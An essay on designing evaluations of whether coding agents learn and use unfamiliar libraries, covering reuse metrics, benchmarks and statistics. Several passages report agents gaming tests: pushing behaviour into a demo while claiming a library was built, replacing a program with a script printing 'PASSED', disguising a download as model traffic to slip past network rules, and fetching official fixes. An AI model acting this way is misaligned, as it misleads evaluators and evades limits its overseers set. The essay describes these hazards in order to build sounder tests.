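Orlanski and colleagues compare sizes in LibraryDesignBench, a benchmark they published in September 2026. In the design phase, an agent writes a library from a list of required capabilities and a few example uses, and chooses the interface itself. In the evaluation phase, three other agents solve problems by writing programs with that library. For comparison, they also solve the same problems without a library, and with the established library that professionals use for such work, such as pandas. The benchmark covers 15 libraries in four programming languages, with 242 problems.

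The agents passed 86.4% of the tests with no library and 85.4% with the established ones. The rates are close partly because the researchers kept only problems that a program can solve without a library. But many ordinary tasks, including the tally task, can also be solved without one.

The benchmark therefore scores each program on size as well as correctness:

```
score      = (share of tests passed)² × simplicity
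simplicity = average over four measures of
             min(expert's solution / agent's program, 1)
```

The four measures are the number of lines, the number of branches, the number of branches weighted by nesting depth, and a count based on the operators and names in the code. Squaring the share of tests passed gives correctness more weight. A program that passes 80% of the tests and is as short as the expert's scores 0.64, while one that passes them all at one and a half times the size scores 0.67. In the tally example, the program that follows the page has two lines and the one with loops has five, so the program with loops would score 2/5, or 0.4, on lines alone.

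On a scale of 0 to 100, the programs written without a library averaged 46.3 for simplicity, and those written with the established libraries averaged 61.5. The overall scores were 34.4 and 46.6. The libraries helped, but the agents still scored far below the experts' 100, even though the prompt told the agents to write as little code of their own as possible.

Simplicity is only an indirect sign of library use, because a short program that avoids the library can be simpler than a long one that uses it. Agents may also have good reasons to avoid a library. Solving a problem without one cost $0.10 on average, compared with $0.24 with the established library. Some agent-designed libraries also led to lower scores than using no library. Programs written with DeepSeek V4 Pro's libraries scored 31.2, compared with 34.4 without a library.

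### How agents end up not using a library

A companion test, LibraryUseBench, gives eight models the established libraries and compares how well they use them. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a score of 66.9. Orlanski and colleagues also gave one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, four prompts that pushed it towards the library with increasing force. They then looked up what had happened to each function or other name that the expert's solution takes from the library:

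| Prompt | Used | Seen but not used | Never seen | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 55% | 9% | 36% | 85.9% |
| Low | 64% | 22% | 14% | 87.3% |
| Medium | 74% | 18% | 8% | 85.7% |
| Detailed | 78% | 17% | 5% | 84.5% |

Use of the library rose by 23 percentage points from the weakest prompt to the strongest, while the pass rate barely changed. Low use of the library with a weak prompt therefore doesn't show that the agent can't use it.

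A high rate of library use doesn't show that an agent learned anything. With the minimal prompt, Luna never opened the library in 24% of its attempts. All of these attempts involved well-known libraries, and in 92% of them the program still imported the library, so Luna was writing from memory. When the models searched a library's files, most of their search terms looked like names of functions they expected to find, and only 16–20% shared a word with the task. Guessing names works for pandas, but it would fail for tally, because an agent would have no reason to search for `pour`.

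Agents also wrote code by hand because they wrongly believed the library lacked a feature. One problem used tantivy, a text search library, and required stemming, which reduces words to their roots. At low reasoning effort, Luna searched for "Stemmer", looked only at the first 100 lines of results, concluded that tantivy had no stemming, and scored 0. All six attempts at higher effort found the feature and scored between 79 and 96.

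A poorly designed library can also lead an agent to write excess code. An AI auditor examined 810 programs written with agent-designed libraries, all of which had failed some tests and were longer than the expert's. It attributed 64% of the cases of excess code to functions that were too rigid or laborious to use, and 14% to missing features, though no human checked its verdicts. These shares probably overstate the libraries' role, because the auditor had to name a library change that would have prevented each problem, even when the agent had made a logic error.

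### Reading a function and not calling it

*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), by Ma, Wang and colleagues, traces these decisions over several tasks in a row. Their benchmark, RepoReuse, which appeared in September 2026, has 75 chains of five tasks each, set in five public Python projects such as the plotting library Seaborn. Each task asks for three new functions. The agent starts each task in a fresh session, but the files it wrote in earlier tasks stay in the project.

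To create each task, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the links between functions in a project, picked a related group, and wrote the task text and a reference solution that calls those functions. The task text never names them, so the agent has to find them. From the second turn on, the reference solution also builds on functions from earlier turns. The task text lists the agent's own versions of these earlier functions, with their parameters and behaviour, and encourages the agent to reuse them. The researchers deleted each project's tests and version history because they might have revealed the answers.

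The functions that the reference solution calls are the reuse targets. There are about four per turn, of which 1.9 come from the original project and 2.4 from the agent's earlier work. The researchers calculate three rates:

```
reuse rate       = targets the new code calls / all targets
read rate        = targets whose code the agent opened this turn / all targets
duplication rate = chains with a rewritten target so far / all chains
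```

The paper calls the read rate "recall", but it has nothing to do with recall from training. A target counts as read if the agent opened at least one line of its body. It counts as rewritten if the new code doesn't call the target but does call at least 80% of the functions that the target calls. The rewrite check covers only targets that call three or more functions, not counting Python's built-in ones.

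Suppose the targets are `pour`, `rank`, `at` and `settle`. An agent opens the code of the first three and writes a program that calls only `pour` and `at`. Its reuse rate is 50% and its read rate 75%, and the two missed functions have different explanations:

| | Program calls it | Program doesn't call it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent read it | `pour`, `at` | `rank`: found but not used |
| Agent didn't read it | (none) | `settle`: never found |

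Ma, Wang and colleagues tested four models in two harnesses over 3,000 turns. In every combination of model and harness, the agents read at least 98.9% of the functions they had written earlier. But reuse of these functions fell from 83.9% in the second turn to 69.1% in the fifth, so the agents were failing to reuse functions they had already read.

In one chain, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash wrote a function that centres a column of numbers within groups. The next task needed the same operation, and the task text listed the function. The agent read the function's code in full, then rewrote the grouping and centring from scratch. Its new file had 262 lines, compared with 68 for the reference solution, and passed all ten tests.

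An agent may sometimes be right to avoid its own earlier work, because rewriting a faulty function is better than building on it. Agents passed every test in only 28% to 72% of turns, depending on the combination, and the faulty functions stayed in the project. The combinations that solved the most turns also reused their own functions the most, which fits the idea that agents avoid faulty code but doesn't prove it. Comparing how often agents reused functions that had passed their tests with how often they reused those that hadn't would help test this idea.

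The pattern for the project's original functions was different. The read rate fell from 83.6% in the first turn to 35.4% in the fifth, but by my calculation from the published results, reuse fell by only about three points, from 65% to 61%. The agents called many functions whose code they hadn't opened in that turn. The researchers suggest that the agents copied these calls from their own earlier files. Since the projects are public, the agents may also have remembered some of the functions from training.

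By the fifth turn, 50.8% of chains contained a rewritten target, up from 13.8% after the first, while pass rates barely changed. The rise looks alarming, but the duplication rate is cumulative and can't go down. If each turn had the same independent 13.8% chance of adding a duplicate, the rate after five turns would be

```
1 − (1 − 0.138)⁵ = 52%
```

So the figures show that duplicates accumulate, but not that agents become more likely to write them. SlopCodeBench, in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs, also found growing redundancy. The measure probably also misses some duplicates. It would not count the loops that replace tally, because they call none of the functions that tally uses internally.

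The way the task text describes earlier work also strongly affects how much of it the agent reuses. In an experiment with Qwen3.7-plus, the model reused 67.8% of its earlier functions when the text listed them, 30.0% when the text didn't mention them, and 29.2% when the text contained their complete source code. The pass rate was between 70% and 72% in all three cases. Seeing the full source code may have led the model to rewrite the functions, but the experiment didn't isolate this effect, because the list came with a specific encouragement to reuse the functions and the source code came with only the general one included in every version.

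### Token calls and other good solutions

A reuse rate depends on a check of which functions the program calls, and such checks can err in both directions. An agent that knows it has to use tally could write this:

```python
def third(shops):
    pour(shops, "region").rank("total").at(3).settle()   # result thrown away
    totals = {}
    for row in shops:
        totals.setdefault(row["region"], []).append(row["total"])
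    return {r: sorted(t, reverse=True)[2] for r, t in totals.items()}
```

The program calls all four functions, so its reuse rate is 100%, but the answer comes from the loops. RepoReuse would miss this because it looks for function names in the program's text. NovelAPIBench's recorder would miss it too, since the program's tally calls are correct.

A check can also penalise a good solution. Suppose a task asks for the second-largest total in each region after leaving out the largest, and the reference solution uses `skip`, which leaves out values without renumbering the rest:

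```python
pour(shops, "region").rank("total").skip(1).at(3).settle()   # reference
pour(shops, "region").rank("total").at(3).settle()           # agent
```

Both lines are correct. The agent's line is simpler and shows a good grasp of how positions work, but it calls only four of the five functions in the reference, so its reuse rate is 80%.

Real libraries offer many more choices. Clap, which Rust programmers use to build command-line tools, has two styles for declaring a program's options. Orlanski and colleagues wrote their expert solutions in the shorter one. An agent that writes good code in the other style calls different functions and produces more lines, so it looks worse on both reuse and simplicity. Luna may have left some of the functions it saw unused because of similar choices. In RepoReuse, the model that wrote each reference solution first chose the functions and then built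 a task around them, so other ways of solving the task may be just as natural.

A tester can reduce this problem by writing several reference solutions in different styles and scoring each program against the one it matches best. In the `skip` example, a second reference without `skip` would raise the agent's reuse rate from 80% to 100%. Adding references doesn't help against token calls.

### Disabling the library

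A more direct test is to change the library and run the finished program again. If tally's `rank` suddenly lists the smallest value first, any program that relies on it should give a different answer:

| Program | Normal tally | `rank` reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the page | north 40, south 50 | north 70, south 80 |
| Hand-written loops | north 40, south 50 | north 40, south 50 |
| Token call, then loops | north 40, south 50 | north 40, south 50 |

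*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) used a check of this kind on libraries that agents had written themselves. The task was to rebuild an interactive data table, written for the web framework React, as a reusable library for another framework, Angular. The tests operated a demo application, which was supposed to get its behaviour from the library. There were 18 runs with GitHub's Copilot agent, nine using Claude Opus 4.7 and nine using GPT-5.5. In 12 of them, the agent could run the 222 tests while it worked but could not read their code.

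In seven of those 12 runs, the agent put some of the table's behaviour, such as sorting, directly into the demo, and the corresponding part of the library was unused or missing. All seven runs scored 221 or 222. One run produced no library, only a single file of 1,758 lines, though the agent reported that it had built the components. In the six runs without access to the tests, the agent always built a real library, but these libraries passed only 148 to 189 tests.

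The researchers then replaced parts of the libraries with code that does nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed after they disabled the library's resizing code. In a Claude run with the same total score, the same change broke 12 of the 29. Eighteen runs are too few to say how often agents bypass the library, but the difference between the runs with and without the tests suggests that letting agents run the final tests may encourage the bypass that testers want to measure.

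The tester should change tally in a way that causes no error, such as reversing the order of `rank`'s results. If `rank` failed with an error instead, a program that uses tally but falls back on loops when something goes wrong would look as if it never used tally. The tester should also change one function at a time, because an agent may use one part of tally and bypass another, for example by grouping the rows with `pour` and then sorting them by hand.

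### Programs that write programs

Agents sometimes work around whole programming languages that are unfamiliar to them. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gives models 80 short programming problems to solve in five esoteric languages, which were designed to be odd. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands for moving along a row of memory cells and changing them. Befunge-98 programs run in all directions across a grid. Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, Shakespeare programs look like plays, and Unlambda builds everything from a few basic functions. Public code in these languages is scarce. Python has about 340 times as many public repositories as Brainfuck, and over 60,000 times as many as Shakespeare.

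When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the top models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. The best score in an esoteric language was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98 with up to five rounds of feedback from running its code. Three worked examples in the prompt raised scores by an average of only 0.8 percentage points. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's programs in Whitespace and Unlambda had invalid syntax, while its programs in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 more often ran but gave the wrong output. Models seemed barely able to program in languages they had rarely seen.

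Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) reported very different results. It tested agents on the same problems in every language except Unlambda. The agents could edit files, run code as often as they liked and keep their files from one problem to the next. GPT-5.4 now averaged 99.7% across the four languages and Claude Opus 4.6 86.9%. Weaker agents still struggled, with Kimi K2.5 averaging 11.3%.

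On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often didn't write the language themselves. They wrote Python programs that generated it, a technique called metaprogramming. This small function produces the Brainfuck code for adding one memory cell to a later one:

```python
def move(src, dst):
    distance = dst - src
    return "[-" + ">" * distance + "+" + "<" * distance + "]"

move(0, 1)    # [->+<]
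move(0, 4)    # [->>>>+<<<<]
```

With such functions, an agent can name its memory cells and let Python count the arrows. Opus 4.6 started doing this on the fourth Brainfuck problem, which requires adding two whole numbers. Its first attempt, 1,884 characters written by hand, failed. It then wrote a generator, which nothing in the prompt had suggested, and the generator's 24,500-character output passed.

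When the researchers forbade generators, Opus's score on Brainfuck fell from 64 problems to 27 and GPT-5.4's fell from 79 to 29. Scores on Befunge-98 also fell sharply. The researchers enforced the rule by removing the agents' command-line access, so the drop may partly reflect the loss of other tools. The generators didn't have to be in Python, since GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems with JavaScript generators and 79 with Rust ones.

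Even without generators, GPT-5.4 did much better than in March, when it solved at most 5 of the 80 Brainfuck problems. The later conditions were more generous in several ways, including allowing three submissions per problem, but the March result clearly understated how well the model could write Brainfuck directly.

The researchers also tried to pass the technique on to weaker agents. They gave them written advice based mainly on Opus's work, and then the same kind of advice together with a small library of Python helper code. The library contained general building blocks and no solutions. The table shows how many of the 80 problems each agent solved:

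| Agent | Language | Alone | With advice | With advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice alone helped little. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini evidently needed working code more than the idea. The helper code was itself an unfamiliar library, so their gains from it also suggest that these two agents could learn a new library quickly, while Haiku couldn't. Checking which helper functions their programs called would make that conclusion firmer.

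All of these models now have stronger successors. GPT-5.4 scored near the maximum on the ordinary version of the test, so the version without generators is probably more useful for comparing newer models.

### Solving the task or learning the target

Sharma and colleagues interpret the generators as adaptation because the strongest agents turned an unfamiliar problem into one they could handle. Programmers do the same when they write in a convenient language and let a compiler produce the machine code. The agents also arguably avoided learning to write Brainfuck, since they did much worse when they had to write it by hand.

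Each reading is right about a different claim, and the two apply differently to a Brainfuck generator and to the loops that replace tally. An agent can't write `move` without knowing what each Brainfuck symbol does, because an error in one symbol would spoil every generated program, but it can write the loops without knowing anything about tally.

| Claim about the agent | Python that generates Brainfuck | Loops instead of tally |
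|---|---|---|
| It can solve the task | supported | supported |
| It understands the target's rules | largely supported | no evidence |
| It can write the target directly | needs a test without generators | no evidence |
| Its code will follow later changes to the target | only if someone updates the generator | no |

For a one-off calculation, only the first claim matters, and five lines of plain Python may be better than a dependency on tally. A company that maintains tally for years cares about the last claim, as in the earlier example of the closed shops.

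Whether working around the library counts as a failure also depends on what the tester asked for. If the task says only to find the third-largest total, an agent that writes loops has done what it was told. *Building to the Test* explicitly required reusable components rather than a demo, so agents that left the library unused failed the task, whatever their scores.

To tell whether an agent can't use a library or just doesn't by default, a tester can run the same tasks with and without an explicit instruction to use it. If the agent writes loops by default but correct tally code on request, it can use the library, and a line in the company's standing instructions may be enough. If it still writes loops, or adds a token call to the library, the tester should check the log to see whether it found the functions it needed, because an agent that read about `rank` and `at` but still sorted the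 totals by hand has a different problem from one that never opened the page describing them.

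## An evaluation design that combines the parts

Any one of these checks can mislead on its own. An agent with a large documentation gain may only be adapting examples, and one that calls every function in the reference solution may have known the library beforehand. The design below runs the checks together on one set of tasks.

### Stating the claim

The first step is to write down what a good score would show. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 78.2% defined what they measured, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% came with evidence of construct validity.

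A claim for tally might be that, given one page of documentation, the agent can write correct programs with a small Python library it has not seen, including where the library departs from convention. This claim does not cover large codebases, entirely new concepts or whether the agent remembers the rules a week later. Bean and colleagues recommend stating such exclusions and measuring the components of an ability separately.

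The tester should also record predictions before seeing any results. Dan Luu did this in *What's the best programming language for coding agents?* and gave each prediction a confidence, from 60% to 98%. For tally, the tester could predict that most wrong answers will come from counting positions from zero.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two further checks. Measures of the same ability should agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less with measures of other abilities (discriminant validity). With results from a dozen or more agents, a tester can see whether scores on departures from convention correlate with scores on unseen combinations. If both correlate just as strongly with scores on ordinary pandas tasks, the test is probably measuring general coding skill.

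### Building the tasks

Suppose the tester invents 20 small libraries and writes ten tasks for each. Every task has a twin for a familiar library, with the same data, the same question and about the same number of calls. Two or three tasks per library depend on a departure from convention, and some require a combination that the page doesn't show. The tester records these properties for each task before any agent runs:

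```
task            gap between the second- and third-largest total in each region
right answer    north 30, south 10
old habit       north 20, south 20     (positions counted from zero)
functions       pour, rank, at, settle
departures      positions count from one; nothing runs before settle()
combination     two positions from one ranking, not shown on the page
familiar twin   the same table and question in pandas
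```

Faulty tasks are common even in well-known benchmarks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. In 141 of them, the main fault was that the tests required behaviour, names or files that the instructions never mentioned. When the researchers revised an instruction, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution had to solve the task from the new text alone.

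The same check works for an invented library, where a programmer who has only the page and the task should be able to pass. The tester can also confirm that the reference solution passes, and that an empty submission and a solution written from the old habit both fail. Volunteers who know neither library can attempt both twins to show whether the two are equally hard.

### Choosing tasks and conditions for each model

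Checking novelty separately for each model, as NovelAPIBench does, leaves each model with a different set of tasks. To compare their six models, Liu and colleagues used the 1,405 tasks common to all six sets.

With two agents, keeping every task and reporting both baselines is simpler. But if either agent calls a library's functions correctly without being shown them, the tester drops the whole library for both agents.

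Each agent then attempts the tasks under three conditions, with a fresh session for each attempt:

| Library | Material | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | Its own page | Main score |
| Novel | None | No-documentation baseline |
| Familiar twin | A page of equal length | Shows whether the task itself is hard |

The evaluation software records calls to the library in every condition. The tester then reruns the finished programs with altered library functions to catch calls that don't affect the programs' results. The tester can use a smaller sample for the versions that separate interference from difficulty and for the padded prompts that control for length.

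### Keeping a private set

Most of the libraries should stay unpublished, because public tests can lose their usefulness quickly. OpenAI, for example, stopped using SWE-bench Verified after 18 months. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some tasks private and labeling published ones with a canary string, a unique marker that makes copies easy to find in training data.

A private set also becomes less private with use, because every run on a hosted model sends the documentation to the company hosting the model. The tester should check whether the company's terms allow it to train on this data, and replace some of the libraries after each major round. Running the same unchanged agent on both the old and new sets helps show whether the new libraries are harder.

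A replacement must be more than a renamed version of a published library. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows how shared origins can go unnoticed. Qiu first separated maths problems by template, but most of the questions behind the pilot's templates also appeared, at another difficulty level, in the data meant to be independent.

### Two agents with the same score

Suppose agents A and B attempt all 200 tasks, 50 of which depend on a departure from convention. Two rows in the table, the scores on the remaining 150 tasks and the share of all tasks passed with the library, can be calculated from the others.

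| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| With documentation | 80% | 80% |
| Without documentation | 10% | 60% |
| Normalised gain | 78% | 50% |
| Tasks that depart from convention | 70% | 35% |
| Remaining tasks | 83% | 95% |
| Passes that use the library | 90% | 60% |
| All tasks passed with the library | 72% | 48% |

A and B tie at 80% only because of the mix of tasks. If no task departed from convention, B would score 95% and A 83%. If half of them did, A would score 77% and B 65%. A company whose internal library closely follows pandas might reasonably prefer B, at least for short programs that nobody has to maintain.

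The evidence that A learned is fairly strong. A's success depends on the documentation, it copes with most of the departures, and it usually uses the library. The table doesn't show whether A can handle unseen combinations, so the tester has to score those tasks separately. It also doesn't show whether A would do well with a large codebase or a new concept.

B's baseline may come from prior knowledge of the libraries or from writing plain Python instead. The tester has to read the programs B wrote without documentation to find out which.

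If B used only plain Python when it didn't have the documentation page, its gain of 20 percentage points understates how much it got from the page. With the page, B passes 48% of the tasks using the library. In that case, all of those library solutions depend on the page, including the many for tasks B could have solved in plain Python.

B's 35% on the departures may overstate how well it follows the library's unusual rules, since hand-written loops can pass without encountering them. Of B's 160 passes, 64 don't use the library. Its 17 or 18 passes on the departures could all be among those 64, in which case B followed none of the unusual rules. A has only 16 passes without the library, so at least 19 of its 35 passes on the departures must have used it. The tester should therefore report library use on the departures separately.

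B may default to plain Python unless someone asks for the library, so its results don't show that it can't learn one. A second run that tells B to use the library would test this explanation. B's failures on the departures are evidence of interference only if its wrong answers match those the tester recorded for the old habit. B could also fail because those tasks are harder, which the familiar twins help to rule out.

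### How far clustering widens the margins

The differences between A and B also have to be larger than chance would produce. With 200 independent tasks, a score of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points either way. But tasks from the same library aren't independent. An agent that misreads the rule for `.at` may fail every tally task that needs a position, so ten tally tasks provide less information than one task from each of ten libraries.

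The within-library correlation measures this. It is 0 if the outcomes of tasks in the same library are unrelated, and 1 if an agent always passes or fails all of them together. Survey statisticians use it to calculate the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of a score. For ten tasks per library and a correlation of 0.2:

```
design effect       1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2             = 2.8
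effective sample    200 / 2.8                      = 71 tasks
plain margin        1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200)    = 5.5 points
clustered margin    5.54 × √2.8                    = 9.3 points
```

The 0.2 is an assumption, and real values vary widely. Qiu found a correlation of about 0.74 among maths problems generated from the same template. The standard deviation of a small model's score on 100 such problems was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Among tasks from the same software project in SWE-bench Verified, the typical correlation was about 0.03. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that clustering roughly tripled the standard error on one reading test and barely changed it on another.

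Adding libraries helps more than adding tasks to each one:

| Libraries | Tasks per library | Total tasks | Effective sample | Margin at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 71 | 9.3 points |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 83 | 8.6 points |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 111 | 7.4 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 5.5 points |

With 20 libraries and a correlation of 0.2, no number of tasks could bring the margin below 7.8 points.

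A tester with very few libraries can't estimate this uncertainty reliably from the test itself. Qiu tried a standard method that repeatedly resamples whole groups of problems. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects and never with one project. Qiu recommends estimating the correlation from earlier results or from a pilot with at least 15 sources.

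Some differences between A and B are much more certain than others. If we ignore pairing, the 50-point gap between their baselines has a margin of error of about 13 points. The 35-point gap on the departures has a margin of about 21, because it rests on only 50 tasks. The 28-point gap between their normalised gains has a margin of about 29, so it could be chance. Most of that uncertainty comes from B, whose gain is divided by only 40 points of room for improvement.

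Even these margins may be too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that the usual formulas are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred items.

### Paired comparisons

Both agents attempt the same tasks, so the tester can compare them task by task. Suppose that, out of 200 tasks, both agents pass 140, each passes 20 that the other fails, and both fail 20. The average difference is zero. Ignoring clustering, the margin of error for that difference is 7.8 points if the tester treats the two scores as unrelated and 6.2 points if the tester uses the differences on each task.

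Pairing helps because some tasks are easy or hard for both agents, and that shared difficulty cancels out. Pairing works just as well for comparing one agent with and without documentation. The right formula for this design is Miller's version for paired differences within clusters.

### Repeated runs

The same agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A gap remained even when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, was set to zero. Runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their text, and small differences in wording sometimes led to different searches and opposite results.

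For the typical variation they observed, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that it takes nine runs per agent to detect a 2-point difference four times out of five. Detecting a 5-point difference as reliably takes two runs, and a 1-point difference takes 36.

These figures describe how precisely a tester can compare agents on a fixed set of tasks. They don't cover uncertainty about how the agents would do on other tasks. Orlanski and colleagues likewise say that their confidence intervals cover reruns but not other kinds of library.

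Miller shows how the two kinds of uncertainty combine:

```
variance of score = (variation between tasks + variation between runs / K) / n
```

Here *n* is the number of independent tasks and *K* is the number of runs per task. In Miller's example, where every level of difficulty is equally common, two runs per task cut the variance by a third compared with one run, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. In another example with 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest difference that the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points, though clustering would raise both figures.

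Repeated runs also show how consistent an agent is. One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues passed 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It passed 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. An agent that has learned tally's way of counting should apply it every time, so the share of tasks it passes on every attempt is worth reporting alongside the average.

### Floors and ceilings

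Tasks that every agent passes or every agent fails can't distinguish between agents. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash did equally well on 591 of the 642 tasks. On the other 51, which were hard, GPT-6 Astra passed 46 and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 30.

Dan and colleagues chose those hard tasks partly because models had failed them, which tends to lower those models' scores. A tester who wants a harder set should choose the tasks with one group of agents and measure another, or at least rerun the chosen tasks.

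In the example, B's 95% on the conventional tasks leaves little room for a better agent to score much higher. The tester could add longer combinations, or compare how many runs each agent needs before its first correct program.

### Keeping answers out of reach

An agent can find answers in its environment even if it never saw them in training. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) distinguishes this runtime leakage from contamination and measures it by running the same tasks in the original environment and in a cleaned one.

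Internet access is the most obvious source. In early runs for *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), two families of models downloaded the official fix in 71% of attempts, so the researchers discarded them. The coding-tool company Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor removed the project histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Some of that drop may have occurred because the agent also lost access to ordinary documentation.

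Blocking a list of websites may not be enough. Dan and colleagues allowed connections only to the model, and one agent still tried to disguise a download request as traffic to the model.

An agent can inspect installed packages, so a strict baseline leaves tally out of the agent's container, the sealed environment in which it works, and tests the finished program elsewhere. A second baseline can include the package without its documentation to measure how much the agent learns by exploring. The tester should also remove other programs that use tally, because their code provides worked examples.

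Files from earlier runs can also spoil a test by changing which program it runs. Luu describes a comparison of programming languages in which one test called a program at a path that didn't exist. An agent working in Go fixed its own failure by creating a link from that path to its program. After that, the test ran the Go program whichever language it was supposed to check. The Rust programs' failures were recorded only because their tests had run before the link existed.

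Such leaks don't always raise scores. In *PBT-Bench* (2026), agents read leftover backup files in 8.0% of 4,800 workspaces, but rerunning all the affected groups of runs showed no detectable effect on the results. Other leaks give away the whole solution. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that in 519 of 2,698 coding tasks, the finished code was still in the project's main branch.

The safest arrangement is to use a new container for every attempt and a separate one for grading. Dan and colleagues showed why grading needs its own container. In the original setup, an agent could get full marks without changing any source code, by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED".

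### Differences between harnesses

A difference between A and B can be attributed to the model only if both use the same harness and settings. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points out that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in one harness and 55.4% in another.

Liu and Han doubt that harnesses matter this much in general, because few comparisons include a repeat of the same setup. They ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated many of the runs. On 45 hard tasks, switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. No harness was best for every model, but some differences between harnesses were real. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses with one model, and 14 points above one of them with another.

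Both findings support naming the harness and its version, and repeating runs before crediting the harness with a gain. Hardware limits belong in the report too. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) reports that they alone produced a 6-point gap in Anthropic's experiments.

### Model graders

Ordinary tests and recorded calls can answer most questions about a tally program. Testers may still want a language model to judge why a program failed, or whether it bypassed the library for a good reason, but these judgements add errors. Engineers who reviewed the 200 tasks that partly automated audits had flagged for SWE-Bench Pro V2 rejected the flags on 45.

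*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that the usual error bars leave out the effect of choosing a particular grader and prompt, and that they were 53–70% smaller than corrected ones in the applications studied. Adding more tasks doesn't remove this error, because the same grader can make the same mistake on all of them. A tester can have people label a random sample, then see how much the results change with another grader and another wording of the prompt.

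### Reporting checklist

Bean and colleagues suggest publishing a completed checklist and explaining any items left out. This one covers tests of unfamiliar libraries:

| Topic | What to report |
|---|---|
| Claim | The ability tested, what the test excludes, and predictions made in advance |
| Libraries | Their number, source and level of novelty, and how many are private |
| Tasks | Number per library, how people checked them, and results on the familiar twins |
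| Novelty | Baseline for each model, with any correct library calls it made unaided |
| Material | Everything the agent could read, and its length in tokens |
| Main scores | Results with and without documentation, and tasks helped or harmed |
| Departures | Score, share of wrong answers that match the old habit, and library use |
| Combinations | Score on combinations absent from all the material |
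| Library use | Share of all tasks passed with the library, and the effect of altering it |
| Agent | Model version, reasoning setting, harness version, tools and limits |
| Isolation | Network rules, installed packages, cleaning between runs, and where grading took place |
| Statistics | Runs per task, paired differences, clustered margins and the correlation used |
| Graders | Model and prompt, and agreement with people |
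| Exclusions | Tasks and runs removed, with reasons |
| Version | Date of the task set, and any changes since the last round |

### Costs and a smaller version

The full design requires 1,800 attempts per agent, with each of 200 tasks run three times in each of three conditions. The library studies described earlier reported costs of $0.24 to $3.40 per program, which would put the total between about $430 and $6,100 per agent. The total also depends on the harness. For one model, Liu and Han found that the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest.

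People's time will often cost more. At the pace of CL-bench's experts, 20 libraries would take about 400 hours, plus the time to write working code. Dan and colleagues' engineers spent 404 hours just reviewing and repairing existing tasks. A language model can draft the libraries and tasks, but people still have to choose the unusual rules and check that the tasks are fair.

A team with less money could use ten libraries, each with a single page of documentation and four tasks:

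| | Combination shown on the page | Combination not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Follows convention | one task | one task |
| Departs from convention | one task | one task |

Running each task twice, with and without documentation, takes 160 attempts per agent and costs roughly $40 to $540. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that calculates paired and clustered comparisons, so the team needn't write its own statistical code.

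With the same correlation of 0.2, the margin at 80% is about 16 points, before counting any benefit from the second run. That is small enough to detect the difference between A's and B's baselines. The 35-point gap on the departures would only just exceed its margin of about 32, and differences of 10 points would be too small to detect.

The smaller version leaves out the familiar twins and the altered libraries, so it can't measure interference precisely, but the team can still count the wrong answers that match an old habit. With only 160 short programs per agent, people can read them all, which removes the need for a model grader and catches most of the bypasses that automatic checks would miss.
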